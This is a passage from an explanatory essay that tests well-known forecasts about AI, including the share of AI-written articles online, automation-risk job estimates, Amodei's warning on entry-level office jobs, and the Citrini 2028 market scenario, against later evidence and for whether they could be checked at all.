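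Read as a forecast of 90%, the claim was therefore far too high for articles, but right about the direction. "As much as 90%" sets only an upper limit, however, so it would technically be correct even if the true figure were 5%. Articles are also only part of what people put online, and Graphite did not count pictures, videos or social media posts. Europol's definition included anything people had altered with AI. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many articles now mix human and AI writing, so the answer depends partly on how much AI help makes an article synthetic.

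The figure is also a poor measure of harm. Europol was worried about fraud, disinformation and a loss of trust in what people see, and one convincing fake video of a president could do more damage than many unread articles. According to Graphite, AI-written articles mostly don't appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers, so although they make up half of what people publish, they may be a much smaller share of what people read.

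### Jobs "at risk" and jobs lost

The best-known figure for jobs has had a similar history. *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether machines could do the work of 70 occupations, then used an algorithm to extend those judgements to 702. They counted an occupation as high risk if its estimated probability of automation was above 70%.

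Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, but many people took their 47% figure as a forecast of how many jobs would disappear. The number employers automate depends on wages, laws, the cost of the machines, whether customers accept them, and whether a machine takes over a whole job or just part of it. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz and colleagues looked at the tasks that individual workers do and put only about 9% of jobs at high risk. More Americans had jobs in 2025 than in 2013, which would refute a forecast of mass unemployment but not an estimate of what machines could do.

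The 47%, RAND's trillions and the Senate staff's figure of nearly 100 million jobs are all estimates of exposure. Such estimates can help officials decide which workers may need retraining, but a finance ministry would be making a serious mistake if it entered them into a budget as expected unemployment.

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* estimated that by 2025 a shift of work from people to machines might displace 85 million jobs across 26 economies, while 97 million new roles might emerge. Quoting only the first figure makes the forecast sound alarming because it leaves out the net gain of 12 million jobs.

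The Forum's figure of 85 million jobs displaced by machines was never testable, although its date made it look as if it would be. Statistical offices count people in work and people looking for work, but not jobs lost to machines. A cashier who lost a job to a self-checkout in 2021 looks the same in the data as one whose shop closed because of the pandemic. The Forum also relied heavily on a survey of large employers' plans, which companies don't always carry out.

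### Entry-level office jobs

In May 2025, Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The warning includes figures, but its deadline could fall anywhere from May 2026 to May 2030, and "could" does not specify a probability.

There are some signs of trouble in office work. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US found that America had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. According to Axios' report on the study, *1m+ missing jobs*, white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs. If Amodei's warning were coming true, the early stages would look roughly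 like this, because employers who need fewer beginners can stop recruiting them.

It is much less clear that AI caused the decline, and the researchers call it only a possible cause. The decline began about five months after ChatGPT came out, when AI could do very little office work unaided. Interest rates had also risen sharply, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The figure of 1.5 million assumes that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its old rate. Nobody can observe whether it would have, and the same problem applies to the Treasury's 2016 warning about Brexit.

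Researchers could narrow the dispute by comparing similar employers that adopted AI at different times, or occupations that are equally sensitive to interest rates but differ in how much of their work AI can do. If hiring fell mainly where AI was in use, the evidence that AI caused the decline would be much stronger. But companies that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, such as having hired more people than they needed in 2021.

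Job losses are still far below what Amodei described. In an American labour force of about 170 million, 10% unemployment would mean 17 million people out of work, and white-collar employment has fallen by about 4% of that number. But the period his warning covers has more than three years left, and AI can do much more office work now than it could in 2023. So far the warning looks right about which workers would be affected first, though AI has not been shown to be the cause.

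### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published a scenario written as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, unemployment has reached 10.2% and American shares have fallen 38% from their peak. AI works so well that companies use it to replace their office workers. Those workers then spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut more staff.

Citrini said the memo was a scenario, not a prediction, but shares in several of the companies it named fell on the next trading day. The fall fits the experiments on vivid stories but doesn't prove that the same effect caused it, because other events also move share prices, and an investor can reasonably sell after learning of a risk that still seems unlikely.

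The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that companies adopt new technologies gradually, and that job advertisements for software engineers were increasing even though theirs is one of the first occupations AI should affect. This was good evidence that the crisis had not begun in early 2026, but weaker evidence about 2028, since Citrini had not claimed that the crisis was already under way.

By December 2026, shares had fallen, but apparently for a different reason than in Citrini's scenario. In early November the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, was about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web, and Xinhua reported that it was slightly lower on 4 December. Reuters attributed the November fall to worries about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether politicians would slow the construction of data centres. In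 Citrini's scenario, shares fall because AI succeeds too well. Counting the recent losses as a sign that the scenario is coming true ignores this difference in cause. The employment figures don't match the scenario yet either, because the rest of the economy has added far more jobs than office work has lost.

The memo's two figures will be easy to check in June 2028, but its authors can't be proved wrong because they gave no probability. In a 2026 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, economists instead gave forecasts that depend on how quickly AI progresses. Like LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime losses, these treat how capable AI will become and how that would affect the economy as separate questions, which Citrini's memo combines. Separating them lets a reader expect rapid AI progress but doubt that it would put 10% of Americans out of work.
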